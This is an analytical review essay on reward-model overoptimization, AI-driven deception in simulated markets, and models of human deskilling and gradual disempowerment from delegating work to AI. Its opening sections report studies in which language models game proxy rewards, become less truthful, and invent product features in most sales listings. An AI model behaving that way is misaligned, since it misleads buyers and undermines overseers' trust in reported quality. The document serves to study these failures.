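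Reddit text could have caused some of that decline, since *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports that imitating such text is enough to make models less truthful. But Scott and Roberts also report a decline when training used ordinary chat data and Reddit influenced only the reward. In those runs, toxic language decreased in five of the six models, so an omitted attribute improved. The theorem rules out such an improvement for a complete optimizer because it assumes that every attribute uses up a shared budget, but politeness probably uses little or none of a language model's budget.

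### Does true quality rise and then fall?

El and Zou measured their models only before and after training and did not combine persuasion and honesty into one measure of true utility, so their results can't show the rise and fall seen in the school example. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurement of that curve.

Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these comparisons to serve as proxies. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold score. They did this with both best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and reinforcement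 learning, which changes the language model itself.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized answers and the original ones. The gold score R, counted from zero at the start, followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at log d = α/β − 1 and declines more gradually, returning to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the divergence.

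Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fitted the data, and they note that the second probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. But they chose the first using only data for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. They also compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, so greater ability did not make the decline start earlier. Two sizes are too few to show whether this holds generally.

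The gold score is itself a model's estimate of quality. The proxies and the gold model belonged to the same GPT-3 family and might make the same errors, in which case real quality could begin to fall before the gold score does.

Later studies have varied the training method, the gold model or the kind of reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model. It again used a model, GPT-4, as its measure of true quality.

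The formula that Aouad and colleagues give for the attainable improvement still fitted with a gold model of 70 billion parameters when noise had reversed a third of the comparisons. Their proof also helps explain the downturn. It uses an ideal proxy that scores each answer at its expected true score, given the data. Maximizing this proxy under a looser limit on divergence can't lower the expected true score, because the proxy score and the true score are equal on average. Too little data alone therefore causes a plateau. A decline requires a proxy that uses its data less well than the ideal one, as real reward models evidently do, at least for unusual answers.

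In recent experiments, the gold score still rises and then falls as training continues. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes training with rubrics, or lists of criteria for grading answers. On medical questions unlike those used in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

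*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports the same divergence in a legal model, using accuracy as the measure of true quality. The model's accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% at training step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, while its proxy reward increased. In a larger test of 320 questions at the end of training, it got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and only four right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. Accuracy did not rise between the three checkpoints, though it could have risen before step 15.

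The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a rise followed by a decline as inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among a model's answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect proxy alone does not guarantee this pattern. For example, a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so selecting on it does no harm. Other possible patterns are steady improvement, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. The outcome depends on which answers the proxy overrates, as the theory of error tails also implies.

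### Complaints, guarantees and time

Simulated customers never receive the product, so they can't return it or warn anyone else. No rival answers El and Zou's simulated speeches and posts, and no newspaper corrects them. But when El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model for the election task, the company's system rejected the job as unsafe, although it accepted the sales and social media tasks.

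Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, add a marketplace that can punish dishonest sellers. Their language models write product listings under competitive pressure and, despite instructions to be honest, invent product features in 63 to 80% of listings. The platform can't check the products and sees only complaints, some of them mistaken. It lowers a seller's reputation by

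c(1 + λr) · max(0, D − τ),

where D is the complaint rate, τ is an allowance for mistaken complaints, r is the seller's current reputation between 0 and 1, and c sets the overall severity. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinize trusted sellers less, so the penalty increases with reputation. With their λ of about 3.6, the same excess of complaints costs a seller with a perfect reputation 4.6 times as much as one with none.

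The models invented far fewer features once doing so reduced their sales, provided they also received a short reminder to reconsider their behaviour after their rating fell. This is evidence that an institution can limit the damage without measuring honesty directly. But it works only if enough misled buyers notice and complain, which is more likely when a "waterproof" watch leaks than when food is falsely sold as organic.

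Competition can also undo such protections. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) reports that combining reputations with warrants, a form of guarantee, nearly eliminated deception when sellers faced higher fees or debts, but in a price war deception returned to about the level found with reputations alone. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), telling ten models that their economic survival was at stake raised their rate of choosing harmful content by an average of 15 percentage points, without any training.

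Language models can also change through selection without intent, as in the laboratory model. In one condition of *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents came to write less and answer less accurately, although nobody had told them how the market paid or given them feedback.

All of these experiments are short. One of El and Zou's training runs took one to two hours on a single graphics processor, and the prosecutors trained for 100 steps. Over years, customers might learn to distrust sales pitches, or voters might get used to invented figures and stop checking them. El and Zou's audience could not change in either way, because its 20 characters stayed the same throughout and remembered nothing between messages.

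## Agent-based simulations of people who delegate to machines

Unlike El and Zou's simulated audience, real people change when they hand work to machines, because they get less practice. An agent-based model can simulate this change over thousands of tasks, along with people copying whatever seems to work for others. Two recent models of delegation give opposite results. In one, people who rely on an AI lose their skills. In the other, groups avert disaster more often when their members let machines act for them. The models differ mainly in how success is defined.

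### People who forget how to do the work

*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) simulates 1,000 people in NetLogo, a program for building agent-based models. Each person starts with some competence in six skills, rated from 0 to 1. At every step, a random task arrives that requires certain levels of some of these skills. Harder tasks, and those further beyond the person's skills, would take more effort to do alone and create more pressure to leave them to the AI.

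Skills change with use. If a task requires a skill at level r and the person currently has level s, the skill grows by

0.05·(1 − s)·r when the person works alone, and
0.00105·(1 − s)·r when the AI helps.

With s = 0.5 and r = 0.8, a person gains 0.02 in skill from a task done alone but only 0.0004 from one done with the AI. Repeated use of the AI also erodes skill, at an atrophy rate between 0.002 and 0.004 in the main runs. Because an assisted task can add at most 0.00105, the model's rules ensure that people who always delegate end up with very little skill. Di Santi and Florida say they are not estimating how fast real people lose skills, but testing whether certain measurements can distinguish healthy cooperation with an AI from unhealthy dependence.

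Their main measurement compares the person and the AI working together with whichever of them does better alone:

gain = (joint performance − better performance alone) / better performance alone.

If a technician diagnoses 70% of faults correctly, an AI 80%, and the two together 92%, the gain is 15% relative to the AI alone. The drift rate is how much people's unaided performance has changed since the previous test, and measuring it requires switching the AI off from time to time.

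Di Santi and Florida compared people who always use the AI, people who never do, and a mixed group whose baseline probability of using it was one half. With an atrophy rate of 0.002, those who always used it performed exactly as well as the AI alone. The mixed group did 2.8% worse than the AI, and those who never used it did 26.5% worse. The next table shows the mixed group at four atrophy rates, averaged over 20 runs. Using the AI makes people more inclined to use it again, and the mixed group ended up using it for far more than half of their tasks.

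| Atrophy rate | Tasks done with the AI | Skill | Performance without the AI | Overall performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 84% | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.965 |
| 0.002 | 79% | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.972 |
| 0.001 | 77% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.978 |
| 0 | 76% | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.979 |

Skill is two-thirds lower in the top row than in the bottom row, but overall performance is only 1.5% lower, so an employer who saw only the last column would hardly notice the loss of skill.

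The drift rate, which Di Santi and Florida consider the best indicator of long-term harm, barely reflects the decline in unaided performance either. For people who always delegated, it averaged −0.0004 per step, with a standard deviation of 0.0039 between runs, so it was indistinguishable from zero. This is probably because Di Santi and Florida calculated it near the end of each run, when these people had little skill left to lose. Comparing unaided performance with its level before the AI arrived would have revealed the decline.

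None of these groups did better than the AI alone, even without atrophy. Di Santi and Florida attribute this to a rule that sets the result of an assisted task at roughly the AI's level. The published averages imply that the AI in the table scored 1, whereas a person with perfect skills scored 0.71 alone. Mixing tasks done at the AI's level with tasks done less well can't raise the average above that level. Di Santi and Florida also found no gain in a search through 2,640 other settings. They report that the best result was a loss of about 6.8%, which is hard to reconcile with their main runs, where one mixed group came within 0.6% of the AI.

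They then changed the rule so that a person's remaining skill contributes to assisted work:

assisted performance = A + α·H·A,

where A is the AI's performance alone, H is the person's, and α is the strength of their cooperation. With A = 0.5 and α = 1, someone who scores 0.6 alone reaches 0.8 with the AI, while someone whose unaided score has dropped to 0.2 reaches only 0.6. Now 556 of 1,215 runs, or 46%, produced a gain, starting at an α of about 0.25. The largest gain was 50%.

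This result is also built into the model, because the new term adds the benefit that the old rule excluded. No run with an AI performance of 0.9 produced a gain. Di Santi and Florida explain that a strong AI is harder to beat, but under the formula, assisted work exceeds the AI's level by a fraction α·H, however good the AI is. An upper limit on performance somewhere in the program would better explain the lack of gains.

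Which rule is more realistic depends on the task. Di Santi and Florida cite a meta-analysis in which people and AI together often did no better than the stronger of the two alone, so the original rule is plausible.

### A game with no margin for error

*Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) models people who delegate a decision that affects others. Six players each receive 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, every player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account. If the account reaches 120 units, the players keep whatever they have left. Otherwise, there is a 90% chance that they all lose it. Researchers use this game, called the collective-risk dilemma, as a simplified version of problems such as climate change.

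If everyone pays 2 in every round, the account reaches exactly 120 and each player keeps 20. If one player pays nothing while the others keep paying, the account reaches only 100, and that player can expect to keep only 4 of their 40 units. Nobody in such a group has a reason to cheat, but everyone can lose their remaining money if a single payment is missed.

The model has five strategies. Three are to pay a fixed 0, 2 or 4 in every round. A reciprocal player pays what the others paid on average in the previous round, and a compensatory player does the opposite, paying 4 after the others paid 0 and 0 after they paid 4. Both pay 2 in the first round.

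People can play directly or delegate, and the only difference is when they can make mistakes. Direct players may pay the wrong amount in any round. Players who delegate can err only before the game, and the machine then follows its instructions perfectly. Some choose a ready-made agent and may pick the wrong one. Others program an agent by setting its first payment and its responses to payments of 0, 2 and 4, and may get any of these four settings wrong.

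A short calculation shows why an imperfect machine can do better than a person who decides directly. Suppose all six players want to pay 2 in every round, and each payment has a 5% chance of being wrong. Playing directly, they make 60 payments and get three wrong on average. If overpayments and underpayments are equally likely, the group reaches 120 in about 62% of games.

If people choose ready-made agents, they make only six choices per game, and in 74% of games all six are right. Many wrong choices are also harmless, because a reciprocal or compensatory agent pays 2 when everyone else does, and an agent that always pays 4 helps the group. Only the agent that never pays is dangerous. If each wrong agent is equally likely to be chosen, the group succeeds in about 93% of games.

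Terrucha and colleagues simulate a population of 100 players who use these strategies and tend to copy others with higher earnings. Very occasionally, a player switches to a random strategy. When nobody makes mistakes, players use the reciprocal, compensatory and always-2 strategies nearly all the time, and their groups almost always succeed.

The strategy of never paying becomes much more common among direct players as soon as there are any mistakes. Among players who delegate, it spreads more slowly as the error rate rises, but it becomes the most common strategy at a rate of about 0.18 with programmed agents and 0.3 with ready-made ones. The table gives the highest error rates at which delegation has the advantage.

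| Advantage of delegation | Programmed agents | Ready-made agents |
|---|---|---|
| Groups succeed more often than direct players | up to 0.16 | up to 0.45 |
| Groups contribute more than direct players | up to 0.10 | up to 0.18 |
| Delegation prevails when players can choose | up to 0.09 | up to 0.38 |

At error rates between 0.18 and 0.45, groups with ready-made agents contribute less on average than direct players but still succeed more often. Average contributions are a poor measure of success in this game because money above the target achieves nothing and a group that narrowly misses the target may lose everything.

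The advantage of delegation depends largely on two assumptions. Terrucha and colleagues give every kind of mistake the same probability, because there is no experimental evidence for what the probabilities should be. But choosing a strategy for a whole game is probably harder than choosing one payment, and the advantage shrinks if people who delegate err more often. The model also leaves out players who notice their own mistake and make up for it in the next round. This favours machines, because a person who has delegated can't intervene until the game is over.

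### People who play through machines

The same game had already produced encouraging results with real people. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) reports that 8 of 12 groups reached the target when people played directly, compared with 13 of 15 groups using ready-made agents and 7 of 8 using agents that participants had customized. The preprint, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), says that participants who chose a ready-made agent saw the options labelled only with letters, with no comment on their fairness.

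Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that the agents worked as commitment devices, because someone who has delegated can't respond to seemingly selfish players by giving up halfway. But the experiment was small, and even with both kinds of delegation pooled, chance alone would produce a lead at least this large about one time in six. The benefit also nearly disappeared when people played alongside agents from groups that had succeeded, and only 11 of these 16 mixed groups reached the target.

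A larger experiment contradicted the simulation in one important case. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) put 460 people into groups of four. Each group had to contribute a total of 80 or face a 50% risk of losing everything. Some people played directly, while others programmed an agent. In each round, players chose from either three payments (0, 2 or 4) or five (0, 1, 2, 3 or 4).

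With five options, 91% of the groups that played directly succeeded, compared with about half of those that delegated. Delegating groups contributed close to the target on average, but their totals varied so much that many fell short. Direct players could watch the account and adjust their payments, and many paid more in the early rounds than in the later ones. With three options, delegating groups paid an average of 92 units in the first game, significantly more than direct players, but did not succeed significantly more often.

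This experiment differs from the simulation in several ways, including group size and risk. At a risk of 50%, a player who pays nothing can expect to keep 20 units, the same as one who pays a fair share and reaches the target. The experiment shows that the simulation's result may depend heavily on the assumption that people can't correct themselves, but because of these differences it doesn't refute the simulation.

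Delegation had a different benefit between games. After the first game, participants were unexpectedly told that they would play again with the same group, and those with agents could reprogram them. People who had delegated and failed raised their contributions much more than those who had delegated and succeeded. Groups that had failed while playing directly tended to contribute less in the second game and fail again, though there were only seven such groups. With three options, the delegating groups' average fell from 92 to the target of 80. Their agents were too rigid during a game, but reviewing them between games made them more accurate.

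### A simulated society without people

*Do AI agents trump human agency?* (Astobiza, 2025) examines what the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls the obsolescence regime, in which AI systems gradually displace human judgment. Its simulation, also written in NetLogo, has four types of artificial agent. Cooperators hold the group together, defectors pursue their own gain, super-reciprocators reinforce cooperation, and free riders exploit the efforts of others.

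Astobiza ran the simulation for 157,097 iterations and recorded 12 measures while varying conditions such as resources, stress and agent density. Agents reached a strong consensus at densities below 0.4, but above 0.8 they split into competing groups. Cooperation lasted only when the resource setting was at least 6. Alignment, which measures how far the agents' behaviour converges on common goals, stayed between 0.28 and 0.37 in all conditions.

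In *When artificial agents begin to outperform us*, a post about the study, Astobiza writes that the pattern suggests human agency shrinks as artificial agents get better at alignment and optimization. He reasons that the simulated society became stable but lost diversity, and that real AI systems may likewise leave less room for human judgment.

The simulation can't support this conclusion because it contains no people. Nobody in it delegates a decision, loses a job or overrules a machine, so human influence can't change. Cooperators, defectors and free riders are also common in models of human societies. Relabeling the AI agents as villagers would leave the results unchanged, and the study would then seem to be about how villages cope with scarcity.

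Even the claim about diversity has little support. The alignment score always stayed between 0.28 and 0.37, which is weak evidence of growing conformity, and the society fragmented at high densities. The abstract warns readers not to mistake the agents' rule-following for intelligence.

Astobiza connects the simulation to society by analogy. One of his examples is hiring, where language models filter applicants by fixed criteria and leave recruiters less to decide. This may well be happening, but the evidence for it comes from studies of hiring, not from the simulation. A relevant model would need people who make some of the decisions, a rule for when machines take over, and a measure of how much outcomes still depend on what people want.

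### Whether success includes what people lose

In the collective-risk model, the payoff accounts for the disaster the group wants to avoid, so an agent that earns its owner a high payoff usually helps the group too. The machines' only faults come from their owners' random mistakes, which optimization doesn't push in any one direction. The model therefore has neither a proxy nor an omitted value. If the players also valued knowing how to manage the account themselves, they could lose that ability without any change in the payoff, at least until the machines became unavailable.

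The NetLogo model of skill loss comes closer to the theory of proxies because it has a measured quantity, performance, that largely leaves out skill. But the people in the model don't try to maximize performance. They delegate to save effort, at a rate the modellers partly set in advance, and the model has no true utility function that assigns a value to skill.

Given the published numbers for an atrophy rate of 0.002, an employer who wanted the highest performance would choose full delegation, which scores 1, over mixed use, which scores 0.972. Skill would then fall close to zero, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem predicts for an omitted attribute. Mixed use preserves about 0.54 units of skill and lowers performance by 0.028 units, so it is the better choice if a unit of skill is worth more than about 5% as much as a unit of performance. If skill contributes enough to assisted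 work, as in the revised rule, even an employer who values only performance has a reason to preserve it.

Competition could have the same effect even if no employer maximizes anything. If firms copied the best-performing firm, as the simulated laboratories in Smaldino and McElreath's model copy the one with the most publications, full delegation could spread because of a lead of less than 3%.

An agent-based model of delegation that includes both an optimized proxy and an omitted value may not exist yet. Yang and colleagues' simulated marketplace has both, since its language models become less honest as they compete for sales, but it doesn't model people gradually handing over their work. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes in words a process such a model could simulate. AI systems allocate resources to whatever attracts attention,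 which makes human deliberation look slow and expensive. Institutions therefore delegate more, and people lose the ability to judge the results and eventually to contest them.

Simulating the final step would require a rule for how much skill people need to take a decision back from the AI. Di Santi and Florida's model has no such rule, and their program can switch the AI off for a test at any time, however little skill people have left.

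## Equations for human capacity that shrinks with delegation

Two dynamical models from 2026 have a point at which people become unable to take their work back from an AI. The first concerns people's skills and the second governments' ability to make their own decisions. A third model, of companies, includes a force that counteracts delegation.

### Capability and delegation

In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) describe a society by two numbers between 0 and 1. Human capability, H, is the share of full competence that people have, and delegation, D, is the share of tasks they leave to an AI. The model rests on three axioms: learning builds on existing capability, learning requires practice, and disuse causes forgetting. Together they give the first equation:

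dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

The first term represents learning. It grows with what people already know and with the share of tasks they still do, 1 − D. It slows as they approach full competence. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets people relearn a skill from nothing. The second term represents forgetting, which is faster the more people delegate.

The second equation describes how delegation changes when everyone behaves alike:

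dD/dt = D(1 − D)·[γ(K − H) + δD].

K is the AI's capability on the same scale as H. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate, and γ and δ set the strengths of these two effects, respectively. The two equations form a loop in which delegation reduces practice, so capability falls, which increases the AI's advantage and leads to more delegation.

Park and colleagues set γ and δ to 0.5. Delegation then falls only if people's lead over the AI, H − K, is larger than D, the share of tasks they have already delegated. Human capability can't exceed 1, so once D is above 1 − K, delegation can only rise. If K = 0.9, delegation becomes irreversible by the time people delegate 10% of their tasks, if not earlier.

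The table shows values computed from the equations in steps of one time unit for a weaker and a stronger AI. It uses the published starting values (H = 0.8 and D = 0.1) and rates (α = 0.05 and β = 0.03).

| Step | Capability, K = 0.7 | Delegation, K = 0.7 | Capability, K = 0.9 | Delegation, K = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
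| 50 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

After ten steps, capability has risen to almost the same level in both runs, although delegation has more than doubled in one of them. Someone who tested only people's skills would therefore see no difference between the two societies.

### Where the threshold of 0.85 comes from

Park and colleagues located the threshold with a simulation of 100 people who follow these rules with some random variation. They ran it 50 times for each of 50 values of K. Average final capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at K = 0.90 and 0.05 at K = 0.95. The drop was steepest near 0.85, which they call the critical threshold. They named the paradox after a result in ecology, where enriching the food supply of a prey species can destabilize the whole system.

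With the equations as printed, the tipping point comes at a lower K than in the simulation, and people who start from the same point already become fully dependent at K = 0.8. Two features of the simulation protect capability. It includes a "scope" of 0.7, the share of tasks the AI can do at all, which does not appear in the equations, and it makes the AI unavailable 5% of the time.

The threshold also depends on where people start. In the table, their capability starts at 0.8, so an AI at 0.9 is better than they are from the outset. When Park and colleagues start the equations at a capability of 0.95 with 2% delegation, capability stays near 1 for every K below 1. The 0.85 threshold is therefore specific to one starting point and one set of parameters, and isn't a dangerous level of AI capability in general.

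To apply the threshold to real systems, Park and colleagues estimate K by dividing language models' scores on four tests of general knowledge, coding, medicine and law by those of human experts. The average was 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. Models have improved since then, so on this measure K is probably close to 1, where people in the model who delegate anything end up fully dependent. But exams cover only part of what doctors and lawyers do, and Park and colleagues treat these values as upper bounds.

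### How permanent the loss is

According to Park and colleagues, a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. They estimate that capability would take about 2,000 steps to grow from 0 to 0.5 after the AI disappeared. But their equation gives about 92 steps, because learning speeds up once people have relearned a little. Elsewhere they put recovery at 77.8 steps for the same value of ε.

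If someone withdrew the AI at step 100 of the second run, capability would climb from 0.07 to 0.5 in about 50 steps, so people would regain their skills about as fast as they lost them. The second equation prevents this recovery from starting on its own, because people never take their tasks back while the AI is better than they are. An outside authority would have to keep the AI away for 80 to 90 steps, until capability was close to 0.9, or people would start delegating again. The loss is therefore reversible only if such an authority exists and still has the power to act, and the model does not include one.

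### Failures and compulsory practice

In the model, people end up more skilled with an unreliable AI than with a reliable one, because they practise whenever it fails. At K = 0.9, final capability was 0.127 with an AI that never failed and 0.278 with one that failed 20% of the time. With a 25% failure rate it was 0.346, 2.7 times the value for the AI that never failed.

Compulsory practice works the same way. Without it, capability fell from 0.8 to 0.159. Requiring people to do 20% of their tasks themselves raised the final level to 0.305, which Park and colleagues report as a 92% increase. This is still well under half of the starting level, although they write that such a rule preserves the majority of human capability. Requiring 40% raised the final level to only 0.528.

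Some of these final values are probably not equilibria, although Park and colleagues call them that. If the scope of 0.7 means that people can delegate at most 70% of their tasks, the equations give a capability of about 0.13 at step 200 with a reliable AI, close to the reported 0.127. Capability is still falling at that point, towards about 0.02. If this reading is right, the ratio of 2.7 depends on when the simulation stopped, and a longer run would show a much larger benefit from failures.

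People might make up for a skill they lose by using the time they save to get better at something else. Park and colleagues tested this by adding a second skill to their model. When people spent all the time saved on the skill the AI lacked, their average capability rose slightly above its original level. Once the AI was good at both skills, people's ability in both collapsed.

### School scores without a measure of delegation

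The main empirical test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds' school performance, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. Using three parameters, the model fits the 102 scores with an R² of 0.946.

Park and colleagues used internet access as a stand-in for delegation. The share of each country's population with access ranged from 2% in Indonesia in 2003 to 97% in Sweden. Having internet access is very different from delegating one's mathematics to a machine, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of the period. Because internet access supplies the values of D, the fit tests only the equation for learning and forgetting, not the second equation, which produces the threshold.

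Other models fit about as well. A separate straight line for each country reaches an R² of 0.981, and a simple exponential decline reaches 0.961. Park and colleagues prefer their own model because it has the lowest BIC, a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with extra parameters. Their model scores 521 with three parameters, compared with 541 for the straight lines with 30 parameters and 547 for the exponential decline with 16.

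This comparison seems to favour the model unfairly. Its three shared parameters can't explain why some countries scored far higher than others in 2003, so it must take each country's starting score from the data. Counting those 15 scores as parameters would add about 69 to the model's BIC and put it behind both rivals. On the OECD average, which has only seven data points, the model barely beats an ordinary logistic decline.

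Other factors could also explain the fall in scores. The OECD average fell by 11 points between 2003 and 2018 and by another 17 between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes the pandemic school closures. Park and colleagues mention the pandemic, curriculum reforms and changes in the student population, and accept that their analysis can't establish a cause. They reply that a rival cause would have to follow internet access across 15 countries. That condition is easy to meet, because many things change as a country becomes richer and more connected.

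They call the threshold a hypothesis derived from the model. In their view, current evidence supports the rates of forgetting but not the sudden collapse.

### Does disuse cause forgetting?

Even the rates of forgetting have weak support. Park and colleagues derive each one from a single reported decline. For example, students who had used GPT-4 for four sessions scored 17% lower than non-users on an exam taken without it, which gives a rate of 0.047 per session. But that comparison can't distinguish forgetting the material from never having learned it. For aviation, they treat the 38% of pilots who failed certain tasks as a 38% loss of capability.

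The medical rate, 0.02 per week, comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), the best-known field study of the question. Four Polish clinics introduced an AI that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. From then on, the date determined whether an examination used the AI. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

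The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

Several details make it doubtful that the doctors had forgotten how to find adenomas.

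- They still practised. The 648 examinations without AI are less than a fifth below the earlier 795, and they leave out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the AI arrived. The share of work done with AI rose to about half mainly because the total caseload nearly doubled. Park and colleagues' equation predicts forgetting from that share, however much the doctors practise.
- The caseload grew because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on the waiting list. The doctors may have been busier, and the patients may have differed in ways nobody recorded.
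- Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations. This is below the rate before the AI arrived, though the difference could be due to chance. If the AI helps at all, something other than lost skill may have lowered detection in both groups.
- The decline was largest at the clinics that had started with the highest rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

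Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and attentive on days without AI. That would be a real harm, but a drop in attention could be reversed much faster than a loss of skill. In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who rely on the AI to spot growths may pay more attention to other parts of the examination, such as inspecting the whole bowel lining. They consider this harmless if hospitals ensure that doctors can still work without AI. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as a source of hypotheses.

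A later trial in Norway found no loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
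| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth afterward were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that interval, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth. The evidence on the less experienced doctors is weaker because three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase and the group was gaining experience throughout.

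Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the doctors in their own study had stopped. The decline may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI. A three-year study of 53 doctors, described in *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), makes even a temporary decline less certain. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas continued to improve in examinations without AI, and the others showed no significant change. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that it comes from a single centre and that the research team included developers of the AI.

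*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, treats the Polish result as a signal from one study that can't establish how large or lasting the effect is. That seems right, and the colonoscopy studies together don't support a steady loss of 2% of skill per week. The Norwegian trial comes closest to the condition in which the model predicts the fastest forgetting, because its doctors spent a whole phase working with AI. Their detection rates did not fall significantly afterwards.

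### A government that can only lose capacity

The second model applies a similar idea to governments. In the appendix to *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Subramanyam Sahoo gives two equations for the process in which AI systems favour whatever attracts attention and institutions delegate more as a result. In the first, C is human capacity, meaning an institution's ability to challenge and change what the AI recommends:

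C next year = C this year × (1 − 0.08·D − 0.09·u).

D is again the share of decisions delegated to AI, and u is 1 in a year when the institution doesn't use its capacity and 0 otherwise. In the second equation, delegation is an unspecified function that rises as crises attract more attention and as capacity falls.

Capacity can never recover under these equations. The factor in brackets is never greater than 1, so capacity falls in every year with some delegation and at best stays constant in a year with none. Sahoo attributes irreversibility to the cost of rebuilding expertise once capacity has dropped below a threshold, but the first equation rules out rebuilding at any level of capacity because it has no term for training, hiring or learning from practice.

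The reported time to irreversibility is 15 to 20 years without countermeasures and 25 to 35 years with common ones, such as formal channels for people to contest AI decisions. Readers can't check these figures from the published equations, because the delegation function, the strength of the attention effect and the threshold have no numerical values. An institution that delegated everything and never used its own capacity would have 6% of that capacity left after 15 years. One that delegated half its decisions and kept using its capacity for the rest would have 54% left. Without a value for the threshold, readers can't tell whether either level is below it.

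The countermeasures don't appear in the equations either. Sahoo reports that capacity recovers after a complete redesign of institutions, with protected budgets and decisions reserved for people. The first equation can't produce that result, so the simulation must have included something that isn't in the equations.

Sahoo chose the two rates from ranges in earlier research and did not fit them to data on governments, although he describes them as calibrated. He based the 8% rate for delegation on studies of outsourcing and privatization, including an annual loss of about 8% in the British prison service. He based the 9% rate for disuse on research into organizations that forget their procedures and people who lose skills. Some of the conversions are wrong. For example, one source reports that people's ability to correct an AI declines by 10 to 15% a month, but the appendix lists this as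 10 to 15% a year. A monthly loss of 10% compounds to 72% over a year.

Varying the rates moved the point of irreversibility to between 8 and 50 years without changing the outcome. Sahoo takes this as a sign of robustness, but any positive rate will eventually bring capacity down to any threshold if delegation continues, so the test could not have produced a different outcome.

The historical check is also weak. By Sahoo's classification, US government spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation, and did not recover when the economy did. He gives this as a fall from 86% to 52% of all federal spending, which can't be right, because it would make the total 2007 budget only about $174 billion. More importantly, the figures concern how governments respond to crises and don't measure delegation to AI, so they can't show that delegation reduces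 capacity.

### Companies that pull back

*When Task Structure Is Ignored*, a 2026 system dynamics paper, describes companies whose managers react to the damage, which nobody does in the previous two models. System dynamics models organizations as stocks and feedback loops. A company divides its limited resources between making delegation to AI easier and preparing for it by working out what its tasks involve, specifying them and redesigning the work around them. If delegation grows faster than this preparation, hidden risks build up. After a delay, management responds with restrictions and central approval.

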